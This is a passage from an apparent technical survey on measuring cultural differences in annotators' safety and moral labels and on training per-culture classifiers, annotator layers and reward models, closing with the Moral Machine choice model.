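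Testing many groups creates another problem, since about one in twenty tests will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. In D3CODE, six of the eight regional indices passed the 5% threshold, and three still passed after the correction: sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe.

No statistical method can make up for having too few people. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar) had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India judge whether a chatbot's replies in 1,095 dialogues were safe. This produced 6,570 labels, but from only six people, who can be divided into two groups of three in just ten ways. Even if dividing them by country produces the largest gap of the ten, a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.1. The three Nigerians also agreed with each other only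 slightly, with a kappa of 0.19 compared with 0.42 for the Indians, so replacing one of them could have changed what counts as the Nigerian view.

Ajayi and colleagues found a much bigger contrast with the dataset's original labels, which they take to represent Western culture. The original labels marked 501 dialogues as unsafe, and the new ones marked 959. But in two of the five categories, classifiers had produced the original labels and people had checked only a sample. The new procedure also counted a three-three tie as unsafe. These differences in method could explain a good part of the gap.

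### A term for each source of variation

A permutation test can show that two groups differ, but it can't tell whether the difference comes from culture or from, say, age. For that, researchers use a multilevel model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. Saakyan and colleagues fitted one to each of the eight safety datasets they had found. In words:

rating = baseline + group effect + demographic effects + rater effect + item effect + error

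In symbols, with i for the rater and j for the item:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_C·Cᵢ + β_D·Dᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- β₀ is the baseline, the expected rating from a reference person, such as a young man from an English-speaking country.
- Cᵢ records the rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and β_C is how much each zone raises or lowers the rating.
- Dᵢ records age, gender and, where known, ethnicity, each with its own effect in β_D.
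- uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient this person is than others with the same profile. The model assumes that these values follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width.
- vⱼ does the same for the item, since some posts seem worse to almost everyone.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as a slip of the finger.

When the label is yes or no, the terms add up to the log-odds of a "yes" instead of a rating, with no separate error term. The table below compares the terms using estimates for the hate speech dataset. Each row changes one thing about the reference case, a white millennial man from an English-speaking country, of average strictness, reading an average post.

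| Change | Added to the log-odds | Chance of the label "hate" |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline of −0.52) | – | 37% |
| Rater from the West and South Asian zone | 0.25 | 43% |
| Rater is a woman | 0.25 | 43% |
| Rater one standard deviation stricter | 0.70 | 54% |
| Post one standard deviation worse | 2.07 | 82% |

Changing the rater's cultural zone affects the verdict as much as changing the rater's gender. Replacing an average rater with a fairly strict one of the same background affects it nearly three times as much on the log-odds scale.

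Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the labels differ by culture by fitting the model with and without the zone term and checking whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would. It did in six of the eight datasets, with age, gender and ethnicity already in the model. The exceptions were a dataset of images and the hate speech part of NLPositionality, where 97% of the raters came from a single zone.

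The improvement was small. Adding zones reduced the variance of the rater effect by an average of 4.6%, so over 95% of the differences in strictness between people remained unexplained. One dataset, CulturalFrames, had a reduction of 18.5%, and without it the average falls to 2.7%. Each culture in CulturalFrames rated its own set of images, so the zone effect there may partly reflect the images.

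Grouping countries coarsely may hide some of the effect of culture. The hate speech analysis has only two zones, and one of them combines Singapore and South Africa, the two countries that agreed least. Zones alone didn't significantly improve the fit. The improvement was significant when Saakyan and colleagues instead used the four quadrants of the map, which separate those two countries.

Leaving out the rater effect can make cultural or demographic groups appear to differ when they don't. Fifty labels from one strict woman would then count as fifty separate pieces of evidence that women are strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 262 annotators, using both rater and item effects. An earlier study had reported demographic differences in these ratings, but in the reanalysis none of the annotators' characteristics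 had a clear effect of its own. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the added rater term may be the reason. Their method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so this result doesn't prove that the groups are identical.

Demographic terms also have limits, so recruiting similar samples in the first place is much safer. The model above assumes that gender has the same effect everywhere. When Saakyan and colleagues dropped that assumption for D3CODE, women in English-speaking countries rated comments 0.26 points higher than men on the five-point scale, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points lower. A single gender term would average out these differences and correct neither sample properly. Ethnicity is even harder to correct for because all the hate speech raters from one quadrant of the map shared an ethnicity. Separating ethnicity from culture therefore requires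 assuming that people of that ethnicity in other countries would respond to hate speech in the same way.

### Finding the items on which groups differ

Groups can differ greatly on particular items even when the average difference is small. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to posts containing hateful words, although age had no clear effect overall. Before training separate models, researchers need to know which items the groups label differently.

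Saakyan and colleagues devised a test for this, using the four quadrants as groups. They call an item culturally sensitive if one quadrant would judge it unsafe and the others would judge it safe. The test first estimates, for each quadrant, the probability that most of its people would call the item unsafe. If k of n raters did so, and every possible level of opinion was equally likely beforehand, the true share θ follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The probability of an unsafe majority is then H = P(θ > 0.5). The score for quadrant q multiplies its own probability by the probability that each other quadrant would disagree:

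S_q = H_q × Π (1 − H_r), over all other quadrants r

An item is flagged if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5. Quadrants with fewer than three votes don't count.

One flagged comment in D3CODE attacked the Roman Catholic Church for taking decades to "wise up". All 5 raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant marked it as offensive, but none of the 8 from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

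- For 0 of 8, H = 0.5⁹ = 0.002.
- For 5 of 5, H = 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984.
- The score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98.

This case is convincing, and it fits what the map implies about attitudes to religion. But the test also flags much weaker cases. For example, it flags an item if 2 of 3 raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and 0 of 3 in another do. The probabilities are then 0.69 and 0.06, and the score is 0.64, but the item would lose its flag if one rater changed their mind.

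Averaged over six datasets, about 10% of items passed the threshold of 0.5, about 3% passed 0.7, and 0.4% passed 0.9. Saakyan and colleagues justify the low threshold on the grounds that missing unsafe content is harmful. A low threshold is reasonable for a safety team, but it makes the 10% a poor estimate of how often cultures really differ.

The test can flag an item by chance even when two groups hold identical opinions. If exactly half of each group finds an item unsafe, the test will flag it 22% of the time with three votes per group. If 30% of each group finds it unsafe, the figure is 17%. With eight votes per group, the rate for the 30% case falls to 9%, but the rate for the evenly divided case rises to 26%, because the majority in an evenly divided group can fall either way however many people vote. Evenly divided items are probably common in D3CODE, which was deliberately built to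 include contentious comments.

Shuffling the raters among the quadrants and rerunning the test would show how many items it flags by chance. If it still flagged 8% of items, culture would account for only about two percentage points of the original 10%. Saakyan and colleagues vary the thresholds and the way raters are assigned to groups in their appendices, but they report no shuffled comparison, so the share of culturally sensitive items remains unknown.

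Of the 485 flagged comments in D3CODE, 289 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant and 126 only to the secular, self-expression quadrant, though both had rated nearly the same number of comments. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the flags, because random flags should have fallen more evenly. But the test counted any rating above the lowest point of the scale as "unsafe". If people in one quadrant avoid the lowest point, their quadrant will collect more flags whatever they think of a particular comment.

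The definition also treats condemnation and acceptance differently, because it ignores items that only one quadrant accepts. It leaves out items that two quadrants condemn and two accept as well. "Not wrong" can be as distinctive a label as "wrong", so a team would do better to compare the shares directly.

### Values behind the regional differences

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani and colleagues used the D3CODE ratings to study why offensiveness ratings differ by region. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region containing China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status. Giving people a definition of extremely offensive language narrowed the differences only slightly.

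In the same analysis, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

The researchers then tested whether moral concerns mediate part of the effect of region on ratings. A concern mediates the effect if living in a region shapes how strongly people hold it, and it in turn shapes how they rate comments. The researchers tested the six concerns from their moral questionnaire separately. All six differed by region, but only care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) significantly mediated the differences in ratings.

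Both mediated effects were small, at 0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity. They may also not be causal, because participants filled in the questionnaire after rating 40 comments, many of them unpleasant. Rating those comments could have affected how strongly participants endorsed statements about comforting people who suffer.

To separate personal values from national ones, Davani and colleagues split each person's care score into the country's average and the person's distance from it. Within a country, a person whose care score was one point higher gave ratings 0.14 points higher, a highly significant difference. The country average had no significant effect. They conclude that people's own moral values matter more than their country's norms.

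The care result is weaker evidence than it seems that individuals differ more than countries do. The coefficient for the country average, 0.27, was larger than the personal one but not significant (p = 0.087). This was partly because the study had 4,309 people but only 21 countries, so it could estimate personal effects far more precisely than national ones. For purity, the two coefficients were the same size, and again only the personal one was significant. The variance figures are better evidence for the claim.

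Even those figures don't show that moral values explain the individual differences. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of the same data, the standard deviation of the rater effect is about 0.66 points, and one extra point of care accounts for roughly a fifth of that. The rest could include moral views that the questionnaire missed and personal habits in using a five-point scale.

### Consequences for training by country

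A classifier trained on one country's labels learns to judge roughly as that country's average annotator would. The evidence suggests that these averages differ between countries but describe most people's views poorly. Anyone who uses such a classifier to predict what a particular Nigerian or Japanese user thinks commits the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's opinion from a group's average.

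Sorting people by their values isn't always better than sorting them by region. When Davani and colleagues calculated the group association index for their six clusters of moral profiles, one cluster scored 1.46, higher than any region. Another scored 0.75, which means its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other. A team can record values and try both kinds of grouping, but it should expect the members of some groups to have little in common.

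When a dataset has only a few annotators, like the fifteen who labelled the Japanese commonsense dataset, the model learns their personal strictness along with any cultural patterns. The result of a comparison with another country could therefore depend on which people did the labelling.

The design proposed earlier for the United States, Nigeria and Japan has 25 labels per country for each of 600 test scenarios. For an act that divides opinion, the standard error of the gap between two countries is about 14 percentage points. A gap of 40 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a gap of 20 easily could. Comparing three pairs of countries on 600 scenarios takes 1,800 tests, and about 90 of them would pass the 5% threshold even if the countries were identical, so the list of scenarios on which countries differ needs the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

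If the countries' labels differ on only 3% of the 600 scenarios, that is 18 scenarios. Two models trained on different countries' labels could then agree on 97% of the test set and still differ on all 18, so the team should report results for those scenarios separately.

The team can run these tests before training a model. Shuffling the annotators' countries takes minutes on an ordinary computer. A similar check works on trained models, and Orlikowski and colleagues used one when they compared their demographic layers with layers for randomly assigned groups. If the labels differ no more between the real countries than between the shuffled ones, the team has no good reason to split its data, and one model trained on the pooled labels would have three times as many examples to learn from as a model for a single country.

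## Training one model or several to give each group's answer

If the labels do differ by country, the team has to decide how many answers its system should be able to give. The usual choice is one: pool everybody's labels, take the majority vote on each item, and train a single model on the votes. A small group then has almost no influence. Suppose seven people from group A and three from group B label the same acts:

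| Act | "Wrong" in group A | "Wrong" in group B | "Wrong" overall | Pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting the host with a kiss | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 10 | not wrong |
| Arriving late | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 10 | wrong |
| Refusing a second helping | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 10 | not wrong |

Everyone in group B condemns the kiss, but the pooled labels don't show their objection. Group B's votes change the result only for the second helping, because group A is almost evenly split on it.

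More generally, let w be group B's share of the annotators, and let a be the share of group A that calls an act wrong. If group B is the smaller group, its votes can affect the pooled label only when

(0.5 − w) ÷ (1 − w) < a < 0.5 ÷ (1 − w)

With w = 0.3, group A's share must be between 29% and 71%. With w = 0.1, it must be between 44% and 56%, so a group that supplies a tenth of the annotators loses nearly every disagreement.

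Giving each country one vote keeps larger groups from outvoting smaller ones, but it still overrules many people. In the hate speech dataset of Lee and colleagues, all five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts. A single majority label would contradict one country on another 25.5% and two countries on the remaining 18.3%. Using one label per post can produce cultural flattening, in which a model settles on one dominant answer and loses the differences between groups.

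By the same figures, a model that always gave the verdict of most countries would match a country's own label 87.6% of the time, on average. Giving each country its own answer can therefore add at most 12.4 percentage points, and a classifier that often misreads sarcasm may lose more than that to ordinary errors.

A team can also train one model on all the individual labels instead of the votes. In the example above, it would learn to give the kiss a 30% probability of being "wrong". Its output shows that some people object, but not who they are.

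### Four ways to keep the groups apart

To give different groups different answers, a model needs information about whose answer to give. The table compares the pooled model with four ways of supplying this information. Here f is a whole language model, g is the group and j is the annotator. The encoder is the part of a model that represents the text x as a list of numbers, h(x).

| What the team trains | Probabilities for text x | Labels it needs |
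|---|---|---|
| One model on pooled votes | softmax(f(x)) | Any, with no record of who gave them |
| One model per group | softmax(f_g(x)) | Enough from each group to train a whole model |
| One model with the group named in the input | softmax(f(g, x)) | A recorded group for each label |
| A shared encoder with an output for each group | softmax(W_g h(x) + b_g) | A recorded group, and enough labels per group to train a small output layer |
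| A model of each annotator | softmax(W_j h(x) + b_j) | Many from each annotator, with identifiers |

Separate models are the easiest to understand, but they waste data. Each must learn what sarcasm looks like from its own group's labels alone, although most of that knowledge would be useful for every group. A shared encoder learns it from all groups' labels, and only the small output layers W_g and b_g are specific to each group.

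Naming the group in the input takes the least engineering. Lee and colleagues put a country marker, such as "[AU]" for Australia, in front of each post, so the same post could appear five times, labelled "hate" with some markers and "not hate" with others. The countries don't all need to label the same posts, but if each country labels only its own, the model can't separate the effect of the marker from the effect of the posts.

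*CReHate*, the first version of the hate speech paper, describes this kind of adaptation. Its classifier for the perspectives of different nationalities uses transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained for another task. In the next version, *CREHate*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) report that models adapted to all five countries beat separate country models by up to 8.2%.

The full results are less dramatic. Lee and colleagues tried each method with seven pre-trained language models and scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 for "hate" and the F1 for "not hate". These are the averages over all seven models and five countries:

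| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Separate model for each country | 69.2 |
| One model with a country marker | 71.8 |
| Shared encoder, one layer giving all five verdicts | 72.4 |
| Shared encoder, separate layer for each country | 72.5 |

Sharing clearly helped, and the method of sharing mattered much less. The 8.2 points are the best result among about a hundred comparisons. In another comparison, adding country markers to BERT lowered its score on American labels from 67.8 to 63.2. The test set had only about 237 posts, so differences of a few points in a single comparison could easily be due to chance.

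It is less clear whether the shared models learned anything about culture. Each separate model trained on about 1,100 labels, while the shared ones trained on five times as many. The extra labels would have reduced the noise even if all the countries had held identical opinions. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all the labels without country information, which would show how much of the gain came from more data. Another useful control would be a model trained with shuffled country names. If the model with real names doesn't beat both controls, the team has no evidence that it learned how the countries' judgements differ.

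### A layer for each annotator

Ren and colleagues modelled individuals instead of groups. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity. For each concern, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither, which the study calls "absent". The researchers trained a separate classifier for each concern. The simpler version adds one step to an ordinary BERT classifier:

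1. A layer shared by all annotators turns BERT's list of numbers for tweet i, hᵢ, into three scores, lᵢ = W hᵢ + b, for virtue, vice and absent.
2. The annotator layer adds three numbers that belong to annotator j, so the scores become l′ᵢⱼ = lᵢ + Bⱼ.
3. The loss compares the resulting probabilities with the label that annotator j gave.

Training adjusts BERT, the shared layer and the annotators' numbers Bⱼ together. A penalty keeps the average of the Bⱼ close to zero. Otherwise, training could raise all the Bⱼ and lower the shared scores by the same amount without changing any prediction, which would make the Bⱼ hard to interpret.

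Here is an invented tweet about neglect, with two annotators whose numbers average zero:

| | Virtue | Vice | Absent | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores, lᵢ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | absent (48%) |
| Quick to see harm, B = (0, 0.6, −0.6) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | vice (56%) |
| Slow to see harm, B = (0, −0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | absent (70%) |

This version adds only 69 numbers to the model. Because an annotator's numbers are the same for every tweet, they can describe someone who sees harm everywhere but not someone who sees it only in certain kinds of tweet. Ren and colleagues therefore built a larger version. Its shared layer produces 256 numbers, zᵢ, and each annotator has a separate linear map from those numbers to the three scores:

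l′ᵢⱼ = Wⱼ zᵢ + bⱼ

That takes 771 numbers per annotator, which is feasible because the annotators supplied about 5,600 labels each on average.

Macro F1 on individual annotators' labels rose from 62.6 for ordinary BERT to 66.8 with the simple layer and 72.8 with the separate maps. Ordinary BERT gives every annotator the same answer, so it mispredicts at least one annotator's label whenever they disagree. The separate maps helped most on the concerns where annotators agreed least. They raised the score for purity from 56.3 to 72.9, but for fairness only from 69.7 to 74.9.

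Much of the smaller gain seems to come from labelling habits. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, relative to everyone else, and the model did about as well. They argue that the learned numbers contain more than these frequencies because the two sets differ in size. But if the extra content doesn't improve predictions, it is weak evidence of a moral perspective.

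The larger gain may come partly from differences in which tweets the annotators labelled. The annotators formed clusters that had labelled different material, and some of them never labelled the same tweet, so knowing who labelled a tweet gives the model a clue to what kind of tweet it is. Ren and colleagues also had the model predict all 23 annotators' labels for every tweet and averaged the predictions. When they compared these averages with the annotators' aggregated labels, the simple layer did about as well as ordinary BERT, but the separate maps did substantially worse. The researchers attribute this to the model having to predict an annotator's labels for tweets unlike any that the annotator had labelled.

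### Replacing annotators with cultures

A team that has trained an annotator layer can look for cultural patterns afterwards. It can average the Bⱼ of the annotators from each country, then shuffle the country labels among annotators to test whether the averages differ by more than chance. It can also cluster the annotators and check whether the clusters match countries. Ren and colleagues could do neither because they had no access to the annotators' backgrounds. They found that two annotators who both tended to see harm leaned in opposite directions on fairness, so a grouping that works for one moral concern may fail for another.

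The same layer could instead give each culture its own numbers, and the scores would become lᵢ + B_g. Ren and colleagues suggest modelling groups of people with similar perspectives, but they did not test a layer for any kind of group.

The simple version would have a serious weakness. Return to group A, which condemns lateness but accepts the kiss, and group B, which does the reverse. Let s be the shared score for "wrong" and let each group add its own number, with a positive total meaning "wrong":

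- For the kiss, s(kiss) + B_A has to be negative and s(kiss) + B_B positive, so B_B must be greater than B_A.
- For lateness, s(late) + B_A has to be positive and s(late) + B_B negative, so B_A must be greater than B_B.

This layer can only make one culture stricter than the other about everything, however many labels the team collects. The model needs a separate linear map for each culture to learn that they object to different things.

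Sometimes the labels support only an estimate of how strict a group is. The D3CODE raters from China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, for example, were lenient but had little else in common, so a separate mapping for that region could easily fit noise.

The two kinds of layer can also work together:

l′ᵢⱼ = W_g zᵢ + b_g + cⱼ

Here the map W_g captures what members of a culture share, cⱼ captures how strict annotator j is, and a penalty keeps cⱼ small. This resembles the multilevel regression described earlier. To answer for a new user from the same culture, the model leaves out cⱼ. An annotator layer alone can't answer for that user, because it has no parameters for anyone outside its training data.

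This combination would suit the design proposed earlier for the United States, Nigeria and Japan. Each person labels only 40 scenarios, which is enough to estimate roughly how strict they are but far too few to estimate hundreds of numbers per person. Each country supplies 15,000 training labels, which should be enough for a map of its own. The combination should better predict what most people in each country would say. It may not better predict individuals' answers, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that their demographic layers did not.

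### Predicting the verdicts of four quadrants

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could learn the safety judgements of four cultural groups, the quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They took 7,119 items from three datasets: D3CODE, DICES-990 (chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India) and the hate speech dataset. For each item, the models had to predict whether most raters in each quadrant had judged it unsafe.

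The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-Large, with 435 million parameters, and Gemma-3-4B, with about 4 billion, to return up to four verdicts per item. If too few people from a quadrant had rated an item, they left that quadrant's verdict out of the loss, so the models could learn from incomplete data. They also prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, without fine-tuning, to answer as raters from each quadrant would.

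On DICES-990 and the hate speech dataset, the models beat a program that always answers "unsafe". On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat it. All of them scored about the same as the program or worse for the quadrant with secular and survival values and the one with traditional and self-expression values. Gemma did not clearly outperform the much smaller DeBERTa.

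F1 makes this program hard to beat. If a share p of items is unsafe, the program has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (p + 1). With 60% of items unsafe, it scores 0.75. A model that found 67% of the unsafe items with a precision of 85% would also score 0.75, but it would be right about 73% of all items, compared with the program's 60%. The models may therefore have learned more than their F1 suggests. Accuracy, or an F1 that also covers the "safe" verdicts, would show whether they had.

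The targets were also noisy, because as few as three people could determine a quadrant's verdict. If 60% of a quadrant would find a comment unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen members would call it unsafe only 65% of the time. A model that always predicted the quadrant's true majority view would then be marked wrong on 35% of such comments, and the verdicts it was trained on would be equally unreliable.

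There were also few examples on which the quadrants differed. In D3CODE, only 12 comments were unsafe solely to the secular, survival quadrant and 58 solely to the traditional, self-expression quadrant. About 65% of the items went into training, so the training set contained roughly 8 and 38 of these comments. Getting all of them wrong would barely increase a model's loss. Some of these differences were also probably due to chance, since small samples easily produce them.

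More labels per item would reduce the noise, and including more items on which quadrants differ would give the models more differences to learn from. Larger models might also do better, but they couldn't recover opinions that are missing from the labels. The result is a reason not to replace annotators with these models, but it doesn't show that models can't learn cultural differences.

Saakyan and colleagues had slightly more success with an easier task. They fine-tuned both models to separate culturally sensitive comments, which only one quadrant would judge unsafe, from comments that all quadrants considered safe, without having to identify which quadrant would object. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive", but only Gemma's advantage was statistically significant. The researchers propose using such a model to decide which items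 to send to annotators from more cultures. Half of the comments in this test were sensitive, compared with about a ninth in D3CODE as a whole, so in practice a much larger share of the flagged items would be false alarms.

### Reward models for particular countries

Chatbots write answers instead of choosing between two verdicts, so developers often train them with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, x, where someone preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻. If r is the score, the model's probability of that preference is

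P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer either one is 50%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88% for the higher-scoring answer. Training raises the predicted probability of the preferences that people expressed. The developer can then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, so whoever supplied the preferences influences everything it writes.

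In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Their data came from PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to chatbots in English and scored the answers. The scores are preferences rather than moral verdicts. Some conversations were about the death penalty or the distribution of wealth, and others were about learning Japanese or mowing a lawn.

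The researchers started with an existing general reward model and used it to choose training examples. Their method, SCPO, has two steps. Filtering drops pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotator, since they teach it little about the country. Weighting then reduces the influence of the pairs on which the two disagree strongly. If r₀ is the general model's score, a pair's weight is

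W = min(e^((r₀(x, y⁺) − r₀(x, y⁻)) ÷ β), 1)

where β controls how quickly the weight falls. For example, when asked whether rich people control the government, one South African preferred an answer that called the topic complex to one that said certain wealthy people have significant influence. The general model scored the rejected answer 1.4 points higher, so with β = 1 the pair's weight was only 0.25.

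The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries, using a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the person preferred.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the person and the general model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Fine-tuned on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
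| Fine-tuned on filtered pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The SCPO models still gave the general model's answer on about 71% of the pairs where the person disagreed with it. Oh and colleagues intended something like this, because they wanted a country's model to pick up subtle preferences without adopting extreme ones. They also note that strong disagreements can be annotator mistakes. In one of the most extreme cases, the annotator had preferred an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But a strong disagreement can also be a view that most people in the country hold and that the general model missed. The formula gives both kinds the same low weight, so a team measuring cultural differences would need to check which kind it is down-weighting before using it.

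SCPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is also small. Its tuned settings match the best ones in tests that appear to use the same evaluation pairs, which would inflate SCPO's tuned score. Without tuning, SCPO scored 62.7%, only 0.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning. With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, the best version of SCPO scored 63.0%, ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.9%, and the general model without further training scored 62.6%.

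The most impressive result, a gain of almost 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning for Mexico, may depend on very few people. The study included countries with more than 20 participants and kept 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country just above the minimum would have about three people in its test set. The study also didn't compare its models with one fine-tuned on all seven countries together or on a different country, so some of the improvement may come from learning what PRISM participants like in a chatbot, wherever they live.

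In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for 19 cultures by naming the culture in the input. They used a language model to turn about 1,600 written norms from existing datasets into everyday situations that hint at the norm without stating it. Other models wrote possible responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that could see the norm, scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the differences in score to form preference pairs.

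In one scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift. The dataset's norm is that the person should open it in front of them. General reward models gave the higher score to a response in which the person thanked everyone warmly and opened the gift later in private, while the CRISP model gave it to one in which the person opened the gift immediately. Yuan and colleagues built such contrasts to check that their model was not simply rewarding politeness.

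They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to a situation. On their own test set, the larger CRISP model's picks averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for the best general model, which was about 17 times as large. GPT-5.6 Sol was again the scorer, so the CRISP model could have gained by learning which responses GPT-5.6 Sol tends to score highly. CultureForest provides stronger evidence because it is a separate benchmark with its own scoring system. On it, the CRISP model scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choice, and all seven general reward models scored lower than random choice.

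These results show that a small model can learn to apply written norms, but not that people in the 19 cultures agree with its choices. Two annotators checked 100 of the responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other. The annotators had also been given the norm, so this suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol applied the norm much as a person would, but doesn't show whether Germans accept it. With only one norm per situation, the data also can't represent disagreement among Germans.

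Each situation in the training data was written for one culture, so the CRISP model could learn what to do in a German office without using the word "Germany". To test whether the model uses the culture's name, a team could change that name, keep the situation and its possible responses the same, and check whether the model's preferred response changes in the way that people from the two cultures say it should.

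## Learning a group's values from its choices and behaviour

Reward models learn which of two written answers people prefer. Researchers can apply the same idea to actions by showing people two things a machine could do, recording their choices, and estimating how much each consideration mattered to them. The resulting decision model is trained only on choices, not on verdicts such as "wrong". It learns trade-offs, such as how many elderly people a group would let die to save one child. Verdicts on single acts contain little information about such trade-offs.

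### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, in June 2016. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed, and the car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

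A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve test six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. They also vary three other factors at random: whom the car kills if it does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

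In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each of the nine factors, they calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. The strongest preferences worldwide were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones.

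The researchers then described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by nine numbers, one per factor, and had an algorithm group similar countries. It found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Their preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker than elsewhere.
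- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Their preferences for the young and people of high status were stronger, as were those for women and fit people, but they favoured humans over pets less.

These are mostly differences of degree. Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave youth less weight, but they didn't prefer to save the old. All three clusters favoured people crossing legally to about the same extent. This helps rule out the possibility that the Eastern result arose because more people there clicked carelessly, since random clicks would have weakened every preference, including the one for lawful pedestrians.

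Language is also an unlikely explanation, because the same clusters appeared among people who looked only at the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. Self-selection is a more serious problem. The site spread virally, so its visitors were people with internet access and an interest in driverless cars, and they may have differed from their compatriots in ways that varied by country. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but point out, in the data's favour, that people in countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to make choices less like Americans' (a correlation of 0.49).

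The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, and results from the smallest samples also need caution. If 101 people each complete one session, they face 202 dilemmas about age in total, and the standard error of their country's preference for the young is about six percentage points. A country with so few respondents could be assigned to the wrong cluster by chance.

### From choices to weights

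The nine numbers describe what people in a country tended to choose, but a car needs a rule for dilemmas that nobody has seen. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used a choice model, which works in three steps:

1. List the features of each outcome, such as how many of the people it saves are young, are doctors or are crossing on a red light.
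2. Multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The total is the outcome's utility, u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …
3. Convert the difference in utility into a probability with the logistic function, P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay).

Reward models use the same function and learn from choices in the same way, but they compute scores with a neural network instead of the sum used here, which anyone can inspect.

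Suppose a car must kill either a child crossing illegally or two elderly people crossing legally. Two invented countries both give each life saved a weight of 0.6 and add 0.5 if the people spared are obeying the law. Country A adds 1.8 for a child, while country B adds 0.7.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of sparing the child | 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Utility of sparing the elderly pair | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 |
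| Difference | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Probability of sparing the child | 67% | 40% |

A car that follows the more probable choice would save the child in country A and the elderly pair in country B. But if the choice is between one child and one elderly person, both crossing legally, the probability of sparing the child is 86% in country A and 67% in country B, so the car saves the child in both. A difference in weights changes decisions only when considerations conflict, so the number of disagreements depends heavily on which dilemmas a team tests.

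Weights are hard to compare between countries because large ones can reflect either strong preferences or consistent answers. Doubling all of country A's weights would not change which option is favoured in any dilemma, but it would raise the 67% to 80%. Ratios of weights within a country are safer to compare, because careless clicking shrinks all the weights together and leaves their ratios the same. In country A, saving one child is worth as much as saving four elderly people (2.4 ÷ 0.6), and in country B, about two.

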